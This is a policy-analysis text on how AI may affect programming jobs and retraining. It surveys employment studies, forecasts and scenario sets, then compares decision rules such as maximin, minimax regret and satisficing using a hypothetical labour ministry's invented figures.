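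The comparison within firms addresses part of this objection, since a rate rise that hits a whole company affects its exposed and unexposed jobs alike. It does not account for a firm that responds to higher rates by cancelling software projects and leaving its warehouses alone. The economists' stronger evidence is that the pattern remains when they leave out computing occupations and technology firms. Customer service staff, whom neither the technology hiring boom nor the tax change would much affect, show the same fall among the young. This makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to a technology slump. The check is less useful to a ministry interested in programmers, because it excludes them, and they are the group to which all the rival explanations apply at once.

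Another problem with attributing the decline to AI is that, in the payroll data, employment of young developers began to fall around the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, before most firms could have reorganised around it. Massenkoff and McCrory used a different source, the US government's monthly household survey, and found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI. But people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations than in 2022, and the gap opened in 2024. That timing fits an AI explanation better than the timing in the payroll data does. The estimate was only just statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory work for a company with a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects.

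### The Danish study

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached an apparently opposite result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and again in late 2024. The workers came from eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours to compare chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not.

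"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the eleven occupations it studied, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Low take-up doesn't explain this, since 83% of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged them, and 47% did elsewhere. But users saved only about 3% of their working time, roughly an hour a week, and a small fraction of that showed up in pay.

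Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly observe people who already have jobs, so they would mostly miss graduates whom nobody hires. The Danish averages also cover all ages. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 60 are under 26. A 16% fall among the young removes about ten jobs, or 1% of the total, which would be hard to detect in a study of the whole occupation. The countries and the tools also differ. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, when most people used AI through chatbots, and agents that work through a coding task on their own came into wide use later.

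Few firms were using AI in the years that these studies cover. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 4% of firms reported using it to produce goods or services in late 2023 and a little over 9% in mid-2025, and the share has risen since. Low adoption makes the Danish result unsurprising, but the 16% fall in the payroll study seems large when nine in ten firms said they were not using AI. Firms may have hired less in anticipation of AI, large employers may have adopted it early, or some of the fall may have other causes.

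### Whether cheaper software means fewer programmers

If AI doubles what each programmer can produce, whether the country needs fewer programmers depends on how much more software people buy when the price drops. This is the *price elasticity of demand*. In the simplest model, with an elasticity of *e*, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^*e*. Each unit needs half the labour, so employment is multiplied by 2^(*e* − 1).

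In a hypothetical country, 1,000 programmers build 1,000 software projects a year, priced at £100,000 each. AI halves the labour in each project, and competition brings the price down to £50,000.

| Elasticity | Projects sold | Programmers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 707 | −29% |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 1,414 | +41% |
| 2.0 | 4,000 | 2,000 | +100% |

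If each programmer can produce twice as much software, employment grows only if demand more than doubles. Employment has grown this way in other industries. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew because so many more people bought cloth once it was cheaper. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, demand stopped responding and employment fell. Software could be at the early stage of this pattern, since many small firms still run on spreadsheets and would buy custom software if it were cheap enough. There is no settled estimate of how much demand for software rises when its price falls.

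The table is too optimistic about programmers' jobs in one respect, because it assumes that the whole price is programmers' pay. If pay is 60% of the price and the rest goes on sales, offices and computing, halving the labour cuts the price by only 30%. Demand must still double to keep everyone employed, which now takes an elasticity of about 1.9. The price also falls less if software companies keep part of the saving as profit. Buyers also take time to think of new uses, so employment could fall for several years and then recover.

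Total employment is the wrong measure for a retraining programme, because its graduates compete for junior jobs, which can fall even as total employment rises. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5, so that jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,414, but AI does most of what beginners used to do and the junior share of each team drops from 30% to 15%. Senior jobs rise from 700 to about 1,200, while junior jobs fall from 300 to about 210. The payroll study found a similar pattern, with employment holding up among older developers and falling among younger ones.

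### Who could adapt

High exposure may matter less if the people affected can move to other work. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre tried to measure that ability in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026). Their index of *adaptive capacity* covers 356 occupations, or about 96% of the American workforce. It combines workers' savings, age, how far their skills transfer to other occupations, and how many jobs are nearby.

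Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to go together. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-average capacity to adjust. If the two were unrelated, the share would be about half. They are probably related because language models are good at desk work, and many desk workers are well paid, live in cities and have general skills such as writing and analysis. A software developer who loses a job in San Francisco can live on savings for some months and apply for jobs in product management or data analysis. Another 6.1 million workers, mostly clerical and administrative, are in occupations with high exposure and low capacity.

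The index averages over the people now in an occupation, so a ministry should not assume that the developers' good score applies to new entrants. A 45-year-old former clerk fresh from a coding bootcamp has a clerk's savings and three months of technical training. If that person's first programming job disappears, the typical developer's ability to adjust will be of little help. Coding reskilling aimed at displaced clerks could move them from one highly exposed occupation to another without giving them the resources to cope with that exposure. The index also measures only workers' means to adjust, not what they earn after retraining.

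### What these data cannot tell a planner about the next five years

Adults who start a course approved now will be looking for work from about 2028. The employment data include years when AI was much weaker and few firms used it, so the small effects in those years may be a poor guide to later ones. Hong and colleagues point out that AI work meeting 65% of the standard saves little labour, because an employer has to check and repair it, but that the employer can hand over the whole task once the work is good enough. Epoch removed one chart-making task from its test because a model could now usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If many tasks reach that point at about the same time, employment could change abruptly after years of looking stable.

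None of these studies can establish the elasticity of demand for software either. The payroll study compares exposed jobs with unexposed ones, which cannot show whether total demand for software is about to rise. Low hiring of juniors today is consistent with both a long decline in programming and a pause before people start buying more software because it is cheaper.

There is also little evidence about the people a ministry would train. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen group workers by age, so a former shop assistant who becomes a developer at 38 falls into an age group in which developers' employment has held up, despite having no more programming experience than a 23-year-old graduate. The return on the course would depend largely on whether employers treat such a person as a mature worker or as a beginner. A training programme could find out by following its graduates for several years,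 well past England's six-month cut-off.

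## How scenarios of fast and slow AI progress are built

Past employment data cannot show a ministry what its graduates will face in 2030 or 2035, so planners use scenarios, which are coherent and plausible futures against which they test a policy. The American strategist Herman Kahn developed the technique at RAND in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and the oil company Shell turned it into a business tool. In the early 1970s a Shell team under the French planner Pierre Wack stopped extrapolating past trends in the oil market and wrote several accounts of how it might develop. In one of them, the producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. Shell's managers had therefore already discussed such a case when Arab producers cut supply in October 1973 and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Wack later judged the team's earliest scenarios useless because they only put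 numbers on uncertainties that everyone knew about. Managers paid attention once the scenarios explained who would restrict supply and why.

Scenario planners work out what would follow if certain things happened, without estimating how likely those things are, as a forecaster would. A ministry can therefore use a scenario without expecting it to come true, much as a hospital rehearses for a train crash. A scenario is still bad if its parts contradict each other, or if it is so similar to the others in the set that each policy would do as well in it as in the others.

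### Why a date for human-level AI is not enough

The 2023 survey's median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to deployment, since full automation also requires employers to install the machines. Different phrasings of the same question can also shift the median by ten to fifteen years. The answers are unstable between surveys too. The median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 in the previous year's survey.

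The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 median forecasts were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. They do not confirm the survey's 2047, because they concern a different milestone and assume that it arrives this century. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put general AI at about 2033, using a definition that is easier to meet.

The ministry needs to know when beginners' programming jobs might lose their value, and none of these dates is an estimate of that. It can happen long before machines beat people at everything, and in American payroll data the employment of young developers has been falling since late 2022. The 2047 date makes most of a career look safe for a 35-year-old who starts a programming job in 2028, because they would be 54 by then.

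A median also does not show how unsure the forecasters are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So a ministry that fully trusted one expert would still face about half of the uncertainty.

Human-level AI has not arrived, so no one has a record of predicting it, and nobody can yet say which forecasters to trust. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed. Superforecasters have good records on short, precise questions, but that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

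Forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked sooner. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous hard problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. A forecaster who is right about mathematics may still be wrong about jobs, because jobs also depend on what employers do.

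### What the experts disagree about

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to open questions about capability, diffusion and what they call takeoff. The capability question is whether developers can reach human-level AI by making present systems larger and training them on more data. Those who think so note that performance has improved predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that systems trained to predict text lack a model of the world and cannot plan. High-quality public text may also run out between 2026 and 2032. Both sides expect benchmark scores to improve, so better scores would not settle the question. A more telling test would be whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle problems unlike any in their training data.

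Current data also cannot settle the diffusion question, which is how quickly capable systems would change the economy. Rapid take-up with little effect on national productivity would be expected if firms were integrating AI slowly, but also in the early years of a delayed boom like electricity's.

Takeoff is the speed at which AI improves after it matches people at the main cognitive tasks. On the gradual view, developers release each improvement and the public sees its effects before the next one comes. On the rapid view, AI that does most AI research could make years of progress in months, inside laboratories and out of public sight. A third view is that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas will hold progress back for a decade or more. If progress were gradual, a ministry would get some warning from hiring figures. If it were rapid, AI could change greatly between the approval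 of a course and its first graduation, and the effects would not appear in labour statistics until later.

A person's view on one of these questions does not determine their view on the others. Some economists expect very capable AI soon but little change in the economy until the 2040s. Planners therefore do better to build scenarios from separate answers to each question than to label one future "AI by 2030" and another "AI by 2050".

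### Conflicting signals in 2026

Evidence from 2026 supports both fast and slow scenarios. METR reported in January that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling every 131 days, or growing about sevenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) from a small base, which they cannot keep doing once it takes up a large part of their budgets.

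Tests of professional work gave very different results in March. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes an OpenAI test whose tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. On a test built from freelance projects that take several days, the best system reached a professional standard on about 4%. Models have improved since, so both figures are out of date, but the gap probably reflects a lasting difference between tidy tasks and messy ones. METR likewise finds that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result. Much of programming is easy to check automatically, so slow AI progress overall would be weak reassurance that a coding course will keep its value.

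### Scenario sets that already exist

A ministry can start from existing scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four paths for AI capability. It pairs each with a historical parallel and extrapolates the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030.

| Trajectory | What drives it | Historical parallel | Software task in 2030 |
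|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Larger models stop paying off, and no new method replaces them | Airliner speeds after 1960 | 4 hours |
| Slows | Gains continue but cost more, and investors hold back | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | 2 days |
| Continues | Scaling and new methods deliver as they have recently | Computer chips | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Breakthroughs come, and AI speeds up its own development | The falling cost of DNA sequencing | Over a month |

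The task lengths follow from simple assumptions. In the stalled case, the length doubles once from its 2025 level and then stops growing. In the slowing case, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The lower figures are already out of date. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, came in February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. Even the bottom of METR's range, 5.3 hours, is above the stalled path's level for 2030. By late 2026 the best models were close to the slowing path's two days. Progress could still stall from this higher base, so planners can still use the stalled path, but they have to update its starting point. The OECD's experts also warn that abilities may improve unevenly. In one variation on the stalled path, AI gets better at coding and mathematics but stops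 improving in general, which would be hard on programmers but have only mild effects on most other workers.

AI's effect on jobs depends on more than its capability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores each of its five scenarios on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and labour displacement. An earlier set of scenarios combined adoption and labour displacement, but officials separated them to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. Two of the new scenarios have the same capability score. In one, firms keep people involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In the other, firms automate much remote work, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, and only half of the workers replaced find new jobs. Even in the mildest scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and software engineering is among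 the fields losing junior posts.

Tawil sorts opinions about AI by what they imply for workers. The *alarmed* expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade. The *patient* expect it to replace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or more. The *excited* expect it to create more work than it removes. The alarmed differ from the patient mainly over how fast AI improves and how hard firms will find it to adopt, and from the excited over how much new work will appear. Tawil cites hand-weaving as a trade that new demand failed to save. Its jobs and wages fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread, although factory weaving grew later in the same century. A growing industry can therefore leave behind people who learned its older methods, and the same could happen to programmers trained for tasks that AI then takes over.

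The most detailed public scenario of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its coding and then its research, so that each generation helps build the next one faster. In the scenario's late 2026, AI can do what a computer science degree teaches, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and people who can manage teams of AI agents earn well.

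By late 2025 Kokotajlo's own date for human-level AI had moved from about 2027 to about 2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines have become slightly shorter again. The group's model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI could reach this point without the company dismissing anyone, so the milestone would not by itself mean the end of programming jobs. Sarma and colleagues consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 of little practical importance, but it matters more for a coding course, because three extra years could allow several more classes to graduate and gain experience before the milestone.

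### Building a set for coding reskilling

The Government Office for Science has published its method for building scenarios in enough detail that a ministry can copy it on a smaller scale for coding courses. In 2023 its staff, with more than 70 experts, chose five uncertainties that were both important and hard to predict, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They tested every outcome against every other, removed combinations that did not make sense, and reached a shortlist of 13. The experts then voted for five of these.

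Building the scenarios begins with choosing drivers, the factors outside the ministry's control that strongly affect a trainee's pay. The three drivers are AI's capability in software work, its adoption by employers, and the demand for software. International cooperation matters for national strategy but has little direct effect on pay, so it is left out. Teaching quality has a large effect, but the ministry controls it, so it belongs among the policy options.

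Each driver needs a low and a high case. With *limited* capability, AI completes coding jobs that would take a person a few days, but a programmer has to define, check and combine them. With *advanced* capability, it completes projects that would take a person a month and needs only general direction. With *shallow* adoption, firms give AI to their existing staff as an assistant. With *deep* adoption, they reorganise their teams around it and change whom they hire. With *weak* demand, customers buy little more software when it gets cheaper. With *strong* demand, they buy enough to keep total programming employment from falling.

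This gives eight combinations. The ministry removes the two that pair shallow adoption with strong demand, because if firms keep their teams as they are, software does not become much cheaper and price gives customers no reason to buy much more. It keeps the combinations that pair limited capability with deep adoption, because firms could spend years reorganising around AI that already exists.

The ministry then has to turn each remaining story into the number the policy depends on, which is the share of a trainee's earnings gain lost each year. Graduates lose the gain when they leave programming for jobs that pay what they earned before, or when programmers' pay advantage shrinks. Suppose that 5% of graduates leave each year and the advantage of those who stay shrinks by 4%. The average gain falls to 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912 of its previous level, a loss of 8.8% a year. If a share *d* is lost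 each year, a first-year gain of *G* falls to *G*(1 − *d*)^*t* after *t* years. The total gain over a very long career approaches *G*/*d*, which is ten times the first year's gain if *d* is 10% and five times if it is 20%.

The evidence gives only a rough guide to the right value. Employment of young American developers fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and mid-2025, or about 8% a year. But much of that fall probably came from firms hiring fewer beginners, so it is better evidence of a graduate's chance of getting a first job than of how long the gain lasts. The ministry therefore has to use judgement, and it should record whose judgement it was so that others can challenge it.

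| Capability | Adoption | Demand | Effect on a retrained programmer | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Shallow | Weak | Firms still hire and train beginners | Slow |
| Limited | Deep | Strong | Beginners' tasks shrink, and new projects replace some of them | Steady |
| Limited | Deep | Weak | Beginners' tasks shrink, and few new projects appear | Steady |
| Advanced | Deep | Strong | New work goes mostly to experienced staff | Fast |
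| Advanced | Deep | Weak | Programming work shrinks at every level | Fast |
| Advanced | Shallow | Weak | The gain holds until firms catch up, then falls quickly | Left out |

Merging rows loses some detail, but demand matters less to beginners than to programmers as a whole. In the earlier hypothetical country, total programming jobs rose by 41% while junior jobs fell from 300 to about 210.

In the *slow* scenario, AI remains an assistant. Employers keep giving beginners small tasks and letting them learn on the job, and a retrained programmer's earnings gain shrinks only slightly each year.

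In the *steady* scenario, AI takes over much of the routine coding, and firms reorganize their teams around it over several years. Programmers still define and check the work. Some graduates move into that role and others return to jobs like their old ones, so the average gain shrinks noticeably every year.

In the *fast* scenario, AI completes whole projects and employers quickly reorganise to use it. They keep experienced engineers to direct the work and have little use for people with a few months' training. Graduates who found jobs lose a large share of their gain each year. The next step in comparing policies is to assign a number to each of the three.

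### Mistakes to guard against

Officials who see three scenarios tend to plan for the middle one. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted also expected something like the two middle paths, although all of them thought a wide range plausible. Sarma and colleagues warn against settling on comfortable futures that seem probable, and argue that plans for harder cases usually serve well in easier ones. That holds for general preparations such as a good job-matching service, which is useful in any scenario, but less well for the choice of subject. A ministry that closed its coding courses to prepare for fast progress would deprive trainees of real gains if progress were slow. Reports should therefore show how each policy does in every scenario, without marking one as the central case. Some planners write an even number of scenarios so that there is no middle one.

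A small set of scenarios can also leave out the most harmful one. The row omitted from the table is an example. If AI became very capable but firms were slow to use it, coding graduates would do well for several years and the ministry might expand the programme before many classes lost their gains at the same time. A constant annual rate of loss describes this pattern badly. Three scenarios are enough for a discussion among ministers, but the ministry should test its final choice against many more combinations, including ones in which the rate of loss changes partway through.

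Scenarios can change the future they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chip makers adopted as a shared target and then worked to meet. If a ministry publishes the fast scenario and it puts people off learning to code, programmers may be scarce a few years later and their pay may rise. If employers read the same scenario and stop training beginners, they may bring about the collapse in junior posts that it describes. AI companies also benefit from stories of rapid progress, which help them raise money. A ministry can limit these effects by stating the conditions behind each scenario, by asking people without a stake in AI companies to review the assumptions, and by including the reactions of trainees and employers in the scenarios.

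## How to compare policies when nobody agrees on the odds

Even with a set of scenarios, a ministry still has to decide how much a policy's good cases count against its bad ones. A coding course, for example, might do well under slow AI progress and badly under fast progress. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed odds. These rules often lead to different choices, and the easiest way to see why is to apply them all to the same small problem.

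### The ministry's four options

A fictitious labour ministry has money for one programme for adults whose jobs are disappearing. It can fund a coding course, a general course in office and digital skills, or wage insurance, which makes up part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It can also fund a mix, with half the people taking the coding course and half getting wage insurance. All of the ministry's numbers are invented too, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

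Either course costs *C* = £6,000 a person. It raises a trainee's yearly earnings by *g*, compared with what the same person would have earned without it. The gain then shrinks by a share *d* each year. The ministry also counts a pound next year as worth less than a pound today, using a discount rate of *r* = 4%. A first gain that arrives after one year is therefore worth *g*/(1 + *r*) now, and each later year's gain is worth (1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*) times the one before. Adding up this series gives *g*/(*r* + *d*), so:

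net value per person = *g*/(*r* + *d*) − *C*

For the coding course, *g* is £2,000, and *d* is 6% in the slow scenario, 16% in the steady one and 46% in the fast one. Adding the discount rate gives 10%, 20% and 50%, so the gains are worth £20,000, £10,000 and £4,000 before the ministry subtracts the cost. The general course adds only £1,200 a year, but its skills are useful in more jobs, so *d* is 6%, 11% and 16%. For wage insurance, the ministry's economists estimate the net value directly. It is higher when AI progresses faster because more people need the help.

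| Net value per person | Slow | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding course | £14,000 | £4,000 | −£2,000 |
| General course | £6,000 | £2,000 | £0 |
| Wage insurance | £1,000 | £3,000 | £5,000 |
| Half coding, half insurance | £7,500 | £3,500 | £1,500 |

The formula assumes that a career never ends, which overstates the value of the coding course in the slow scenario. For a trainee with 20 working years left, the course would be worth about £11,400 in that scenario instead of £14,000. The other two coding figures would hardly change, because little of the gain in those scenarios lasts 20 years.

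The mix beats the general course by £1,500 in every scenario, even though the general course looks cautious because it never loses money. Decision theorists call such an option *dominated*, and the ministry can drop it without any view about the odds. The general course is a poor hedge because it does well and badly in the same scenarios as the coding course, only less so, whereas wage insurance pays most when the coding course fails. This result depends on the invented figures. If the general course's gain shrank by less than 12% a year in the fast scenario, it would beat the mix there, and the ministry would have to weigh the two options against each other.

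### Averaging at equal odds

The oldest way to compare policies without odds is to treat every scenario as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. The ministry then compares each policy's average across the scenarios. The coding course comes first at £5,333, ahead of the mix at £4,167, wage insurance at £3,000 and the general course at £2,667. It leads because of its £14,000 result in the slow scenario.

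Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to think one outcome more likely than another doesn't justify treating them as equally likely. The result also depends on how the planners divide the future into scenarios. The three scenarios came from merging five combinations of capability, adoption and demand, one of them slow, two steady and two fast. If the ministry gives equal odds to the five combinations, the coding course averages £3,600 and wage insurance £3,400. The course's lead falls from £2,333 to £200 without any new information about AI.

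Averages are more useful for finding out how much the odds matter. Sunstein recommends *breakeven analysis* when the uncertainty has limits. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can go ahead without knowing the odds within that range. The ministry can do something similar with the odds. If it treats the slow and steady scenarios as equally likely, the coding course has a higher average than wage insurance or the mix as long as the chance of the fast scenario is below 50%. Advisers who put that chance at 10%, 25% and 40% disagree about AI but can all support the coding course. If their estimates run from 20% to 70%, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, but they can focus on whether the chance is above or below 50%.

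### Preparing for the worst case

Under the *maximin* rule, the ministry chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. The worst results are −£2,000 for the coding course, £0 for the general course, £1,000 for wage insurance and £1,500 for the mix, so it chooses the mix.

Critics often object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose this way. Sunstein thinks the objection fails when the odds are truly unknown, because giving up a large gain to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster is extremely cautious only if the person knows the chance is one in a million. He accepts that the objection has some force when people know the probability of a terrible outcome is, say, between 0.02% and 0.05%.

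A more serious fault is that a loss no policy can prevent can change which policy the rule selects. Suppose the fast scenario brings a recession that takes £1,000 off the value of every option in that scenario. The differences between the options in each scenario stay the same, but the worst result of the mix falls to £500 while that of wage insurance stays at £1,000, so the ministry switches to wage insurance. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the extreme case, in which one scenario is a disaster whatever anyone does. A planner using this rule will then choose the option that is least bad in the disaster, even if it is only slightly better there and much worse everywhere else.

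### Minimising regret

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that avoids this fault. An option's *regret* in a given scenario is the gap between what it yields and what the best available option would have yielded. The ministry finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rule is usually called *minimax regret*, and British energy planners call it "least worst regret".

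The coding course is the best option in the slow scenario, where it is worth £14,000, and in the steady scenario, where it is worth £4,000. Wage insurance is the best option in the fast scenario, where it is worth £5,000. An option's regret in each scenario is the best option's value minus its own.

| Regret per person | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding course | £0 | £0 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
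| General course | £8,000 | £2,000 | £5,000 | £8,000 |
| Wage insurance | £13,000 | £1,000 | £0 | £13,000 |
| Half coding, half insurance | £6,500 | £500 | £3,500 | £6,500 |

The ministry again chooses the mix, by a narrow margin over the coding course. Wage insurance does much worse than it did under maximin, because regret includes the £13,000 that the ministry would miss out on in the slow scenario. The recession makes no difference, since it lowers every option in the fast scenario by the same amount.

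Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, whose costs were drawn at random between 0 and 1. Choosing by worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and choosing by regret gave 0.329. The advantage is small, and real policies do not have random costs, but the result supports the idea that planners do worse when they focus on scenarios where their choice makes little difference.

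### Asking for good enough

A ministry can also set a standard and look for options that meet it, which decision theorists call *satisficing*. The American social scientist Herbert Simon used the word for deciding what would be acceptable and stopping at the first option that qualifies. For policy, *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends *robust satisficing*, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that produces it in the widest set of circumstances.

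If the ministry requires at least £1,000 a person in every scenario, wage insurance and the mix both pass. The coding course and the general course fail in the fast scenario.

The result depends heavily on the standard, so an official could get a preferred answer by moving it. At £2,000, no option passes everywhere and each of the four passes in two scenarios out of three, so the rule gives no guidance. At £4,000, the coding course passes in two scenarios and every other option in one. At £0, the general course passes, although the mix beats it in every scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, suggest treating a satisfactory result as necessary but not sufficient, so that planners can still rule out dominated options on other grounds.

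### How the list of scenarios decides the answer

If the ministry's experts decide that slow progress is implausible and delete that scenario, the largest regrets become £7,000 for the coding course, £5,000 for the general course, £3,500 for the mix and £1,000 for wage insurance. The ministry now chooses wage insurance. If it deletes the fast scenario instead, it chooses the coding course, which is best in both remaining scenarios. Deleting the steady scenario changes nothing, because no option has its largest regret there.

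Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved that this is typical. When planners choose a single quantity, such as how much to build, and costs curve upwards on either side of the best amount, the answer depends only on two extreme scenarios. The others have no effect unless they become more extreme than those two. The same would be true for the ministry if it could vary the shares in its mix. The regret from funding a share *x* of coding places is £13,000 × (1 − *x*) in the slow scenario and £7,000 × *x* in the fast one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at 65% coding, where both are £4,550. The regret in the steady scenario is never above £1,000, so its figures could change a good deal without affecting the split. When the choice is between whole projects, more scenarios can matter. Anderson and Zachary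 give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes the decision.

Britain has used the rule for years to decide how much electricity capacity to buy in advance. For the 2015 analysis, the operator, National Grid, used five main scenarios and 14 variations on them, such as a severe winter. Anderson and Zachary show that only two of the 19, both variations, determined the recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Planners still had to argue about which extreme cases were reasonable enough to include, even though they had avoided arguing about probabilities.

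According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), the operator now uses fewer scenarios and has had to correct the result. For the winter of 2027–28 it recommended buying 5.0 gigawatts, 0.4 more than the regret calculation gave, to match the caution ministers had shown in earlier years. The panel accepted this but called for a more formal method. It favours using probabilities for things planners can estimate from records, such as demand, power station failures and weather, and keeping separate scenarios for structural changes. A training ministry could do the same, estimating drop-out rates from past data and using scenarios for AI progress.

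Planners can also use whatever limited agreement they have about the odds. Anderson and Zachary propose limiting the rule to sets of odds that meet agreed conditions, for example that an extreme scenario is no likelier than a main one. Suppose the ministry's advisers agree only that the steady scenario is at least as likely as either of the others. For each option, the ministry then finds the largest average regret that any odds meeting this condition could produce. That figure is £3,500 for both the coding course and the mix, so this modest judgement about likelihood removes the mix's advantage.

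### How an option nobody wants can change the choice

A second known defect of the regret rule is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third, because regret compares each option with the best one available. Suppose the finance ministry refuses to pay for wage insurance on its own, though it would accept the mix. The ministry would not have chosen wage insurance alone under this rule, since its largest regret was £13,000. But removing it makes the mix the best option in the fast scenario, at £1,500. The coding course's regret there falls from £7,000 to £3,500, while the mix's largest regret stays at £6,500, so the ministry switches from the mix to the coding course.

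Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose a software college offers a two-year degree that costs £24,000 and raises earnings by £4,000 in the first year. If that gain shrinks at the same rates as the coding course's, the degree is worth £16,000 in the slow scenario, −£4,000 in the steady one and −£16,000 in the fast one. Its largest regret is £21,000, so the ministry would not fund it. But it is now the best option in the slow scenario, which raises the mix's regret there to £8,500. The coding course's largest regret is still £7,000, so the ministry chooses that course.

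This matters most where the options come from firms with an interest in the result. A company that runs coding courses could submit the degree as a bid it expects to lose. Anderson and Zachary proved that adding a suitably designed option can make the rule favour any existing option that is the sole best in at least one scenario. They suggest comparing each option with the median of those available instead of the best, which partly solves the problem by giving one extreme bid less influence. In the ministry's case, the mix then wins with or without the degree on the list, and also when wage insurance is left off.

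Averaging at fixed odds, maximin and satisficing with a fixed standard all avoid this defect, because an option's score depends only on its own results.

### Whether the rules are odds in disguise

Many economists think the ministry should have named its odds at the start. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, anyone who buys insurance or crosses a road reveals the odds they have in mind, and a ministry that picks wage insurance is betting on fast progress whether or not it admits it. Sunstein replies that we could infer odds in the same way from his two Labradors, who also make decisions about cars and strangers. Being able to infer a probability from a choice does not show that there was any good reason to act on that probability.

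A theorem that Savage published three years after his regret rule gives the Bayesian case a stronger foundation. He showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if they were maximising expected value, on some scale of value and with some set of odds. Anderson and Zachary proved a related result for regret: if a planner has at least three options, scores them by any continuous function of their regrets, and never lets a third option affect the order of two others, the planner is minimising expected cost under some odds. So someone who decides by regret either accepts reversals like the ones above or is implicitly using probabilities.

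Minimax regret itself, however, is not just a way of maximising expected value with hidden odds. The mix is an average of the coding course and wage insurance, so at any odds its expected value lies between theirs and can at best tie with them. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which the rule's choice would not even tie for first place at any odds. A Bayesian can still defend the mix by valuing extra pounds less when the programme is already doing well, which makes large gains in the slow scenario count for less. But this is an explicit attitude to risk, which others can question.

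Robust satisficing is more open to the charge of assuming odds. A ministry that prefers the option which passes in the most scenarios counts each scenario equally, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this looks like giving them equal odds. Three operational researchers who defined robustness this way in 1972 noted that their measure was equivalent to giving every scenario equal odds and scoring an acceptable outcome 1 and any other outcome 0.

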